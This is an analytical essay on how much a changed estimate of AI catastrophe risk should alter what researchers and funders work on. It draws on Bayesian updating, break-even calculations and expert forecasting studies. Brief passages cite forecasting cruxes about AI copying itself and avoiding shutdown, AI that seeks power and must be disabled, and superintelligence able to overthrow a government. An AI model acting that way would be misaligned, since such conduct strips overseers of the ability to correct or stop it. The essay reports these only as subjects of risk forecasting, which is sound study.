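# How far a change in estimated AI risk should change what researchers and funders work on

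## The choice and the ideas needed to analyse it

Artificial intelligence already harms people through discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and many researchers think more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. People who want to reduce these harms have limited time and money, so they have to choose what to work on. The choice depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and estimates of that likelihood keep changing.

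A hypothetical researcher studies algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software that treats some groups of applicants worse than others. For years she has estimated a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. In September 2026 she reads in The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans in the next decade above 10%. After reading further and thinking it over, she raises her own estimate to 10%. Should she change fields now that her estimate has doubled?

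Both of her figures are ordinary. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a benchmark, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in mid-2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 1% and 2% if it is slow.

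### Two kinds of work

Catastrophic-risk work is research, policy or other work meant to prevent AI from causing mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. One example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers trace how the internal parts of an AI model produce its behaviour. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Building better protective equipment also counts if it is meant to protect people from viruses designed with AI's help.

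Work on near-term AI harms deals with harms from present or imminent systems, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss, unsafe products and job loss. Some researchers study the harms of facial recognition or how software manages people at work. Others study recourse, meaning what a person can do after an automated system turns down their loan application.

The two kinds only roughly match two research communities, "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares papers from both. Its collection of safety papers includes work on technical bugs and on models that fail when conditions change, and such failures can hurt people today. A project's category depends on the harm it aims to prevent, not on the research community it comes from.

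The word "catastrophe" needs the same care. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By that standard, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from inequality and unemployment within five years at more than 10%, even with practical safeguards in place. Our researcher means something much worse by the word, so she can't use their percentages.

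Some projects belong to both kinds. A method that stops users from talking a chatbot out of its safeguards can hinder a fraudster now and a would-be bioweapons maker later. Transparency rules and audits can also serve both purposes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 609 (9.5%) used terms from both fields. This figure measures shared vocabulary, so the share of work that would reduce both kinds of harm could be higher or lower.

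### Credence, expected value, marginal value, counterfactual impact

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The researcher's credence in an AI catastrophe by 2050, for example, is now 10%. An *update* is a change in credence caused by new evidence. People who work on AI often call their credence that AI causes an existential catastrophe "p(doom)", though Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. The estimates it reports vary widely. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the figure at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, says 10–20% and adds that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild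 guess".

Even a guess can be a credence, which is a measure of how strongly someone believes something. Two people with the same evidence may honestly hold different credences. But the number alone doesn't show how firm the belief is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

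*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

For the researcher's choice, suppose that a year of near-term work saves 0.4 lives in expectation and a year of catastrophic-risk work saves 8*p*, where *p* is the credence that a catastrophe happens. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the method. One way to arrive at the 8 is to imagine a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, and a year of work that removes one billionth of whatever risk there is:

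*p* × (1 / 1,000,000,000) × 8,000,000,000 = 8*p*

Catastrophic-risk work saves 0.4 expected lives a year at a credence of 5% and 0.8 at 10%. The update doubles the value of this work and doesn't change the value of the other option. Given the other inputs, a short formula gives the *break-even credence*, at which the two options have equal value.

Those inputs depend on some large judgements. Research on discrimination rarely saves a life directly, so the 0.4 has to represent fairer hiring and lending, converted into lives at a rate that people will dispute. The 8 includes only people alive today. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, would also count the generations that extinction would prevent, so they would use a far larger number.

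*Marginal value* is the good done by one more unit of work or money, given what others are already doing. The tenth team to audit the same hiring software will probably find less than the first did. Because of these *diminishing returns*, the size of a problem alone can't determine where the next person should work. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk-management standard, which advises putting effort into risks in proportion to their expected harm. That is a sensible starting point, but work on a huge risk has low marginal value if one more person can make no progress on it.

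The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours relies on marginal value when it recommends work on AI risk. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, against more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization alone, and concludes that each extra person can make a bigger difference. This is a fair argument for someone in public health, but it is much weaker for a researcher on algorithmic discrimination, because her current field is small too. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers that used only safety terms and 2,959 that used only ethics terms. Their sample leaves out preprints, where much safety research first appears, so if anything it understates the size of the safety field.

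*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If the researcher takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled, her counterfactual impact is close to zero, however valuable the job is. Similarly, when she leaves her current work, the full value of her audits is lost if nobody else would carry them on, but very little is lost if a colleague would take them over next month. Both the 0.4 and the 8*p* should be counterfactual figures, but people skip this step in many informal comparisons.

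### Why a career differs from a budget

A funder who makes the same update as the researcher faces a different problem.

A career is nearly indivisible. The researcher could give one day a week to catastrophic risk, but expertise, reputation and working relationships build up slowly within a field. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-authorship links joined people in the same camp, so someone who changes camps leaves most of her collaborators behind. The camps do overlap, though. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields.

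People disagree about how hard the move is to reverse. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* makes it sound easy. It says that about 100 hours of reading and conversations is often enough to find a job, and that people will have time to return to their previous work if AI turns out to develop slowly. 80,000 Hours encourages people to make this switch, and the way back may be harder than it suggests, because grants run out and an academic post may no longer be available five years later.

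A funder can divide its budget, so it can respond to a small update with a small shift. A foundation with $10 million a year (again an illustration) can put 70% into near-term work and 30% into catastrophic-risk work, then move to 65% and 35% the next year. Revision has drawbacks for funders too, since an organisation whose grant swings up and down every year will struggle to keep its staff. If the researcher must work in one field or the other, she can't adjust gradually, and a change in her credence either leaves her choice the same or reverses it.

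A funder also directs far more resources than a single researcher. One more researcher barely changes the marginal value of work in a field, so she can treat that value as fixed. A funder that moves several million dollars may fund all the best projects available, after which the next dollar does less good than the first. Diminishing returns therefore matter much more to the funder's choice than to the researcher's.

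### Two extreme answers

One possible answer is that researchers and funders should adjust their work whenever the estimate changes. If expected value is the right guide, the value of catastrophic-risk work rises and falls in proportion to the estimate, and a person who accepts the method but won't act on its results isn't really using it. 80,000 Hours also thinks the next five years are especially critical, and if so, spending one of them waiting for firmer numbers could be particularly harmful.

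Estimates of AI risk can change a lot in a short time, and not always because of new evidence. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports a rise from 3.38% in just over a year, mostly due to a new calculation method and only modestly to new evidence about AI. Estimates also fall. A reader commenting on *My AI vibes are shifting* describes a drop from 5% to 1% and asks what justified it. Someone who changed fields after every such shift would spend much of their career retraining, and even strong advocates of work on AI risk don't ask for this. 80,000 Hours argues that people should prepare for a rapid transformation of the world by AI even if its chance is only about 10%. By that reasoning, someone who already thinks it that likely needn't track every later change in the estimate.

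The opposite answer is to ignore estimates this uncertain. The best argument for doing so is in Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, was 0.38%.

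Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts, under a common scoring rule, before the better forecaster's lead became reliably visible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let others check who predicts AI progress well. That is true of AI progress, where answers arrive within months or years. It helps much less with extinction. (Some critics also call extinction talk a smokescreen for more urgent present harms, as the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven does in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, but that complaint is about attention and would stand even if the estimates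 were good.)

Narayanan and Kapoor, though, object to governments using these numbers to justify costly policies, because a state owes its citizens reasons that they can examine. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A researcher choosing a career and a private foundation are both private decision makers, while a public research agency is closer to the case they object to.

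Ignoring the new estimate isn't neutral either. If the researcher stays where she is after moving to 10%, she acts as though 5% were still right, and that figure had no better foundation. Sceptics also use likelihoods to set priorities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about existential risk from AI may make it more attractive to work on immediate harms, or on problems such as poverty and climate change. If a lower probability is a reason to favour near-term work, a higher one must be some reason to favour work on existential risk. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a middle position. He grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence there is, but proposes ways of handling uncertainty that don't require analysts to state a probability.

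Anyone who rejects both extremes must first measure how far the credence has actually moved, then find the credence at which the choice would change, and check the result against existing prioritization models. An individual can then decide whether to stay in their field, test the other one or switch, and a funder can decide how to divide a budget. A person who can't defend any single probability needs a decision rule that doesn't require one. All three can also look for work that serves both aims.

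## Measuring how far the estimate has really moved

The researcher doubled her estimate after reading an interview, reading further and thinking it over. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives her a way to check whether she should have. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. At 5%, she thinks a catastrophe by 2050 has 5 chances in 100 of happening and 95 of not happening, so her odds are 1 to 19. Then:

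new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 5% sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, which raises their estimate to about 9.5%. To reach 10%, they would need a ratio of about 2.1.

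That is a lot of evidence to get from one newspaper article. People who work on AI safety have given figures like Evan Hubinger's for years, and they would probably give them whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Say she would have put a 90% chance on reading such an interview if a catastrophe was coming and 80% if it wasn't (illustrative numbers again). The ratio is then 1.125, which takes her from 5% to 5.6%, so the rest of the increase has to come from something else.

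### Expecting to be more worried later

Bayes' rule also limits how people can expect their own beliefs to change. Imagine that a major safety evaluation is due next year. The researcher, still at 5%, thinks there is a 20% chance that the results will be alarming, which would take her to 13%, and an 80% chance that they will be reassuring, which would take her down to 3%. Her average future credence is

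0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%

which is where she already is. If the average came out at 7%, she would have reason to believe 7% today. Expected updates must therefore average to zero. It follows that if bad news would raise her estimate, the absence of bad news has to lower it. Someone who moves up after every frightening headline and stays put through the quiet months is breaking the rule.

Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, thinks many people wait too long to raise their estimates of it, and that he did too. In an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4, he describes a familiar pattern in which a new model comes out and some people who weren't worried become worried after trying it. This makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they expected AI to get this good, and could have guessed that seeing it would frighten them, they should have been more worried beforehand.

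In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be 42%. But years ahead, the same person may imagine the scary model only vaguely and say 20% for that case, which lowers the total to 18%. When the model arrives and is scary smart, they jump to 50%, even though they already thought such a model was likely.

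Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070, alongside a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together, those figures implied about an 8% chance of doom if such AI existed. He later realised that he would be far more worried than that if he were faced with such machines, and decided that 5% had been too low. This was strictly a correction rather than an update, since his evidence hadn't changed.

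The zero-average rule also limits how often large increases should happen. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If the researcher at 5% had given herself a 60% chance of reaching 10%, her average future credence would have been at least 6%. A firm sceptic who puts doom at one in five million faces a much tighter limit, and should be 99.99% sure of never reaching 0.2%.

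People can still predict the direction of an update. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger on a river boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. She thinks any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She is therefore 80% confident that she will see no sign and become more worried. The rule still holds because her estimate would rise by only two points, to 10%, and might instead fall to zero. Many people with low estimates of AI risk are in a similar position. They think powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably do no great harm, so they should expect to worry slightly more as it gets closer, but not to jump to 50%.

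This assumes that later fears are more accurate than present ones. Carlsmith admits that this isn't always true. For example, someone with a phobia of flying knows they will panic on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today. He calls whether to trust a later fear a judgement call, and mostly trusts his future self, who will have more data. That seems reasonable when the fear comes from evidence about what AI systems can do, but less so when it comes from the mood that follows a frightening interview.

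### How much one event can tell

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find out which events should change people's minds about AI risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named plausible events that would shift their estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions. Seven superforecasters, and an eighth forecaster with a similar record but not the official title, estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened and if it didn't.

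The team used these forecasts to calculate each question's "value of information", which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief, given how likely each answer is. A question about a shocking but almost impossible event scores low, as does one about a likely event that would change nobody's mind. This score measures changes in belief, whereas the value of information for a career choice is how much better the decision is likely to turn out. The team also expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the score of a question whose answer would remove all uncertainty about extinction.

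| Question | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes, movement or other basic access | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% |
| Success of "superalignment" (popular platform question) | 0.28% |
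| Machines match human intelligence (popular platform question) | 0.14% |

The result of the imagined evaluation that would move the researcher to either 13% or 3% would reduce her uncertainty by about 7%, as measured by entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. The best question in the study was about as informative.

The team compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

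The decimal places in these results are unreliable, because only eight forecasters took part and they gave some of their answers in a minute or less. The forecasters were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, so the ninefold advantage reflects what would change sceptics' minds. The experts who suggested the questions were more worried, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%.

Still, judging by the scores, one event rarely justifies a large update. An AI disaster that killed many people would be an exception, but the forecasters thought such events unlikely, which is partly why even the top score is only 6.34%. Most months bring only news that scored well under 1%. If someone's credence doubles in an ordinary month, they have probably overreacted or their earlier estimate was wrong.

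Even the direction of an update can be unclear. The experts in the study thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems took basic rights from part of a population by 2030 than if they didn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might frighten governments into acting, and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each such question. It added that the worried participants in another of its studies would lower their estimates after a series of deadly warning shots, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

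### Eight weeks of argument

That other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a version of it published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

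Both groups had listened to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group would be reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, the institute expects the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic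 effects and progress in many of its abilities made weak cruxes.

The groups mostly disagreed about things that nobody will observe by 2030. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group). They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics based their answers on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind what humans did to large mammals on most continents.

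This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported a change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The worried group's median odds fell to 0.75 times their starting value, and the sceptics' rose to 1.2 times theirs. The researcher's odds have risen to 2.1 times what they were. Her larger change could still be justified, because many of the participants already knew the arguments well and she may be meeting them for the first time. But if she has followed the subject for years, she should be able to name what she learned that was so much more informative than eight weeks of debate with well-informed opponents.

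### What the expert panels show

Expert opinion has moved less than the headlines suggest. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, which Rose Hadshar summarised with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 and a 12% chance by 2100 that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's mid-2026 panel answered almost the same question, giving 5% and 10% if AI progress is rapid and far less if it is slow. An overall figure would therefore probably be no higher than in 2022.

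AI improved a great deal in those four years. The two panels had different members, and only 30 experts answered the question in 2022, so individual experts may have changed their minds in ways that don't show up in the medians. The 2026 panel also reported before November's news about the speed of AI research. But the researcher can't cite a doubling among experts to justify doubling her own estimate, because these panels don't show one.

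Reported estimates of AI risk can change even when researchers haven't changed their minds, because a report uses a different statistic or a looser definition of catastrophe. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was more than three times the median, so a reader who saw the median one year and the mean the next would think the risk had tripled.

The 2022 tournament also shows that the exact probability can matter little to a choice. The experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. According to Hadshar's summary, both groups would still give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers divided among existential risks. However, the alternatives were dangers such as nuclear war, and the question didn't cover near-term AI harms.

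### Sooner or more dangerous?

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, but mostly in timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had been revising its timelines all year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), group member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

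Less than three months later they changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) announced a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

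Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it can. His median date for full automation is 2040, but that is a much more demanding milestone than automating AI research, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 does not measure the size of their disagreement.

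How much should a shorter timeline change the researcher's estimate of catastrophe? If only powerful AI could cause one, then:

chance of catastrophe by 2050 = chance of powerful AI by 2050 × chance of catastrophe by 2050 if it arrives

Suppose, for illustration, that her original 5% came from an 80% chance of powerful AI and a 6.25% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. If November's forecasts make her certain that powerful AI is coming, her total rises to 6.25%. To reach 10%, she also has to raise her estimate of the danger if it arrives. This kind of news raises the total most for people who doubted that powerful AI would come. If she had started from a 40% chance of powerful AI and a 12.5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, the same forecasts would take her from 5% to 12.5%.

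The 2022 forecasters fit this pattern. Hadshar reports that when a follow-up survey told them to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. By contrast, both groups in the adversarial collaboration already thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so more certainty about its arrival by then could hardly change their risk estimates for the century.

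An early arrival may also be more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare, which would help explain why the 2026 panel's estimates were five times higher for rapid progress than for slow. Lifland and colleagues believe this too, and write that companies aren't on track to make such an AI safe. But the claim about danger needs evidence beyond a measurement of research speed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimates timing and danger separately. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, and a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Kokotajlo and Erdil likewise disagreed separately about how well future AIs will treat people.

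A shorter timeline also moves risk into earlier years, so the chance of a catastrophe before 2030 could rise severalfold while the total chance by 2050 barely changes. The researcher should be careful when comparing her figure with Hubinger's 10%, because his covers extinction within a decade and hers covers a wider set of outcomes over more than two decades.

### One report behind many forecasts

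Several well-informed people changed their minds in the same month, but much of their evidence comes from one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had relied on separate sources. Lifland and colleagues name the assessment as their biggest single source, and it is the first evidence Patel gives. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many other people reconsidered their timelines in response to it.

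METR spent 11 weeks studying data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

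Lifland and colleagues read the report as showing that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. If METR was five times as likely to report what it did with such a speed-up as without one, the odds become 5 to 24, or a 17% chance. Raising the chance above 50% would take a ratio of more than 24, which is high for an estimate with so wide a range. But this calculation relies on the model's 4%, and Lifland and colleagues now think the model was wrong. They also use other methods. For example, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives a date of late 2027. That supports their forecast, but it is partly the same evidence because it comes from the same company.

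Patel also cites OpenAI's figures on its researchers' fast-growing use of AI and, above all, the progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The evidence from mathematics doesn't depend on METR's access to Anthropic, and anyone with the training can check a proof. Applying it to AI research requires a further inference. Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does, because companies mainly want methods that work and care little about theory. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's reservation that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions of its own.

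Patel's change of mind isn't fully independent of the AI Futures Project's either. He thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, for working with him on the essay. If these changes of mind count as evidence, Erdil's unchanged view does too. He debated Kokotajlo three weeks after METR's report came out and still thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was unlikely.

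### Three checks

The researcher can avoid *double counting* by tracing each piece of evidence to its origin and giving each origin one likelihood ratio. Suppose METR's report deserves a ratio of 2 for catastrophe, which is generous. Counting it once raises her credence from 5% to 9.5%. If she reads the report, then the AI Futures Project's forecast, then Patel's essay, and counts each as fresh evidence with a ratio of 2, her odds become 8 to 19, a credence of 30%.

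*Copying peers* is harder to avoid, because other people's opinions do carry information. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that seems to support them. If rational people start from the same beliefs, and their conclusions and rationality are common knowledge among them, they can't end up disagreeing. But real people start from different beliefs and often don't know how others reached their numbers, so the researcher should ask what a colleague knows that she doesn't. A change in the colleague's estimate is some evidence if they have spent months testing AI models, but very little if they have only read the same few blog posts she has.

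To avoid reacting to the latest news, she can do what the institute's forecasters did and write down in advance what her estimate would be if an event happened and if it didn't. When the news comes, she uses the number she wrote when she was calm, unless the details differ from what she imagined. If she wrote nothing down, she can still ask how likely she would have thought this news a month earlier. She should also check whether her estimate ever went down during the quiet months.

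She may do all of this and still end up at 10%. The interview alone can't explain the increase, and a shorter timeline probably can't either if she already expected powerful AI by 2050. She may find, as Carlsmith did, that 5% had been too low. This correction can justify a change of work just as well as new evidence can, and the next headline is less likely to reverse it.

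## Finding the credence at which the choice would flip

Suppose the researcher has made these checks and her estimate is still 10%. Whether she should change her work depends on whether that is above or below her break-even credence, the level at which both kinds of work do equal good.

Call the probability of catastrophe *p*, the share of that risk that a year of catastrophic-risk work removes *r*, and the number of lives a catastrophe would cost *L*. A year of catastrophic-risk work then saves *p* × *r* × *L* lives in expectation. If a year of near-term work saves *N* lives, the two are equal when *p* × *r* × *L* = *N*, so:

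break-even credence = *N* / (*r* × *L*)

In the illustrative example, *r* is one in a billion, *L* is 8 billion and *N* is 0.4. Multiplying *r* by *L* gives 8, and 0.4 / 8 is 5%.

An update changes which option is better only if it crosses the 5% threshold. A three-point rise from 3% to 6% flips the choice, but a ten-point rise from 10% to 20% doesn't, because catastrophic-risk work was already the better option at 10%. The researcher's old estimate happened to be exactly 5%. At 10%, catastrophic-risk work is worth twice as much to her as her current work, leaving aside any losses from changing fields.

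### Changing the other inputs

That answer depends on three other numbers, all invented. Here is what happens to the break-even credence when one of them changes:

| Change to the illustrative example | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| No change | 5% |
| Near-term work saves twice as many lives | 10% |
| Catastrophic-risk work removes a tenth as much risk | 50% |
| Catastrophic-risk work removes a thirtieth as much risk | None (the formula gives 150%) |
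| The catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 50% |
| Counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger | 0.005% |

If the break-even credence is 50%, the researcher should stay in her current work whether she puts the risk at 5% or 10%. If it is 0.005%, she should already have switched at 5%, and so should the typical superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%. In both cases, her update from 5% to 10% doesn't change what she should work on. Two people can agree on the probability and still rightly choose different work if one cares much more about future generations.

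The row about a tenth of humanity matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel included catastrophes not much larger than that in its estimates, so multiplying those estimates by 8 billion deaths would be a mistake. Anyone who uses such a figure should split it by severity, multiply each probability by its death toll and add the results.

Counting lives also leaves out how many years each person would lose. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* counts years instead. In its most cautious case, people have 40 years left on average and extinction comes in 30, so each person loses only ten. If the 0.4 lives saved by near-term work each have the full 40 years left, counting years cuts *L* by three quarters and raises the break-even credence to 20%.

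### What anyone knows about tractability

The tractability of a problem, here *r*, is how much progress extra work makes on it. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, says that nobody has measured it. Hazem assumes that each doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the risk, a rule taken from comments on an internet forum. One more researcher-year on top of the roughly 15,000 in Hazem's calculation would then remove about five millionths of the risk. That is 5,000 times the *r* in the example, and it would lower the break-even credence to 0.001%. Hazem no longer stands by two other inputs, the level of risk and the arrival date of human-level AI, and warns that more of the numbers may be wrong.

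*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives one person's guesses, which vary widely. In the cautious case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point. In the middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by five points. The expected reduction per researcher-year is 5 in 10 billion in the cautious case and 2 in a million in the middle case, 4,000 times as much. These are absolute reductions in the probability, so they correspond to *r* × *p* in the formula. At a 5% credence, the equivalent figure in the example is 5 in 100 billion, a tenth of the cautious guess.

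McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a year of work by the whole field lowers the risk by about one percentage point, starting from 50%. Assuming a field of 1,000 people, each person lowers the risk by an average of one in 100,000 that year. But this average overstates what a newcomer would add, because returns diminish as the field grows. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* observes that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000.

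All these guesses make catastrophic-risk work look better than the example does. They mostly come from people who do this work or are considering it, and none is based on a measured effect.

The effect could also be negative. Commenting on Hazem's estimate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, wrote that the hard part is ending up with a positive impact at all. Another reader, Michael Dickens, thinks much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Suppose the researcher sees a one-in-three chance that her project would add as much risk as she hopes it would remove. Her expected *r* falls to a third, and her break-even credence rises to 15%. If she thought harm was more likely than benefit, a higher *p* would be a reason to avoid the project.

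There is better evidence about the value of some other near-term work. According to Hazem, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for about $3,000 to $5,500. At that cost, the 0.4 lives in the example are worth a donation of $1,200 to $2,200. Nobody has produced a similar estimate for fairer hiring, but if the researcher thinks a year of her audits does as much good as giving these charities $20,000, then at $5,000 a life her *N* is 4 and her break-even credence is 50%.

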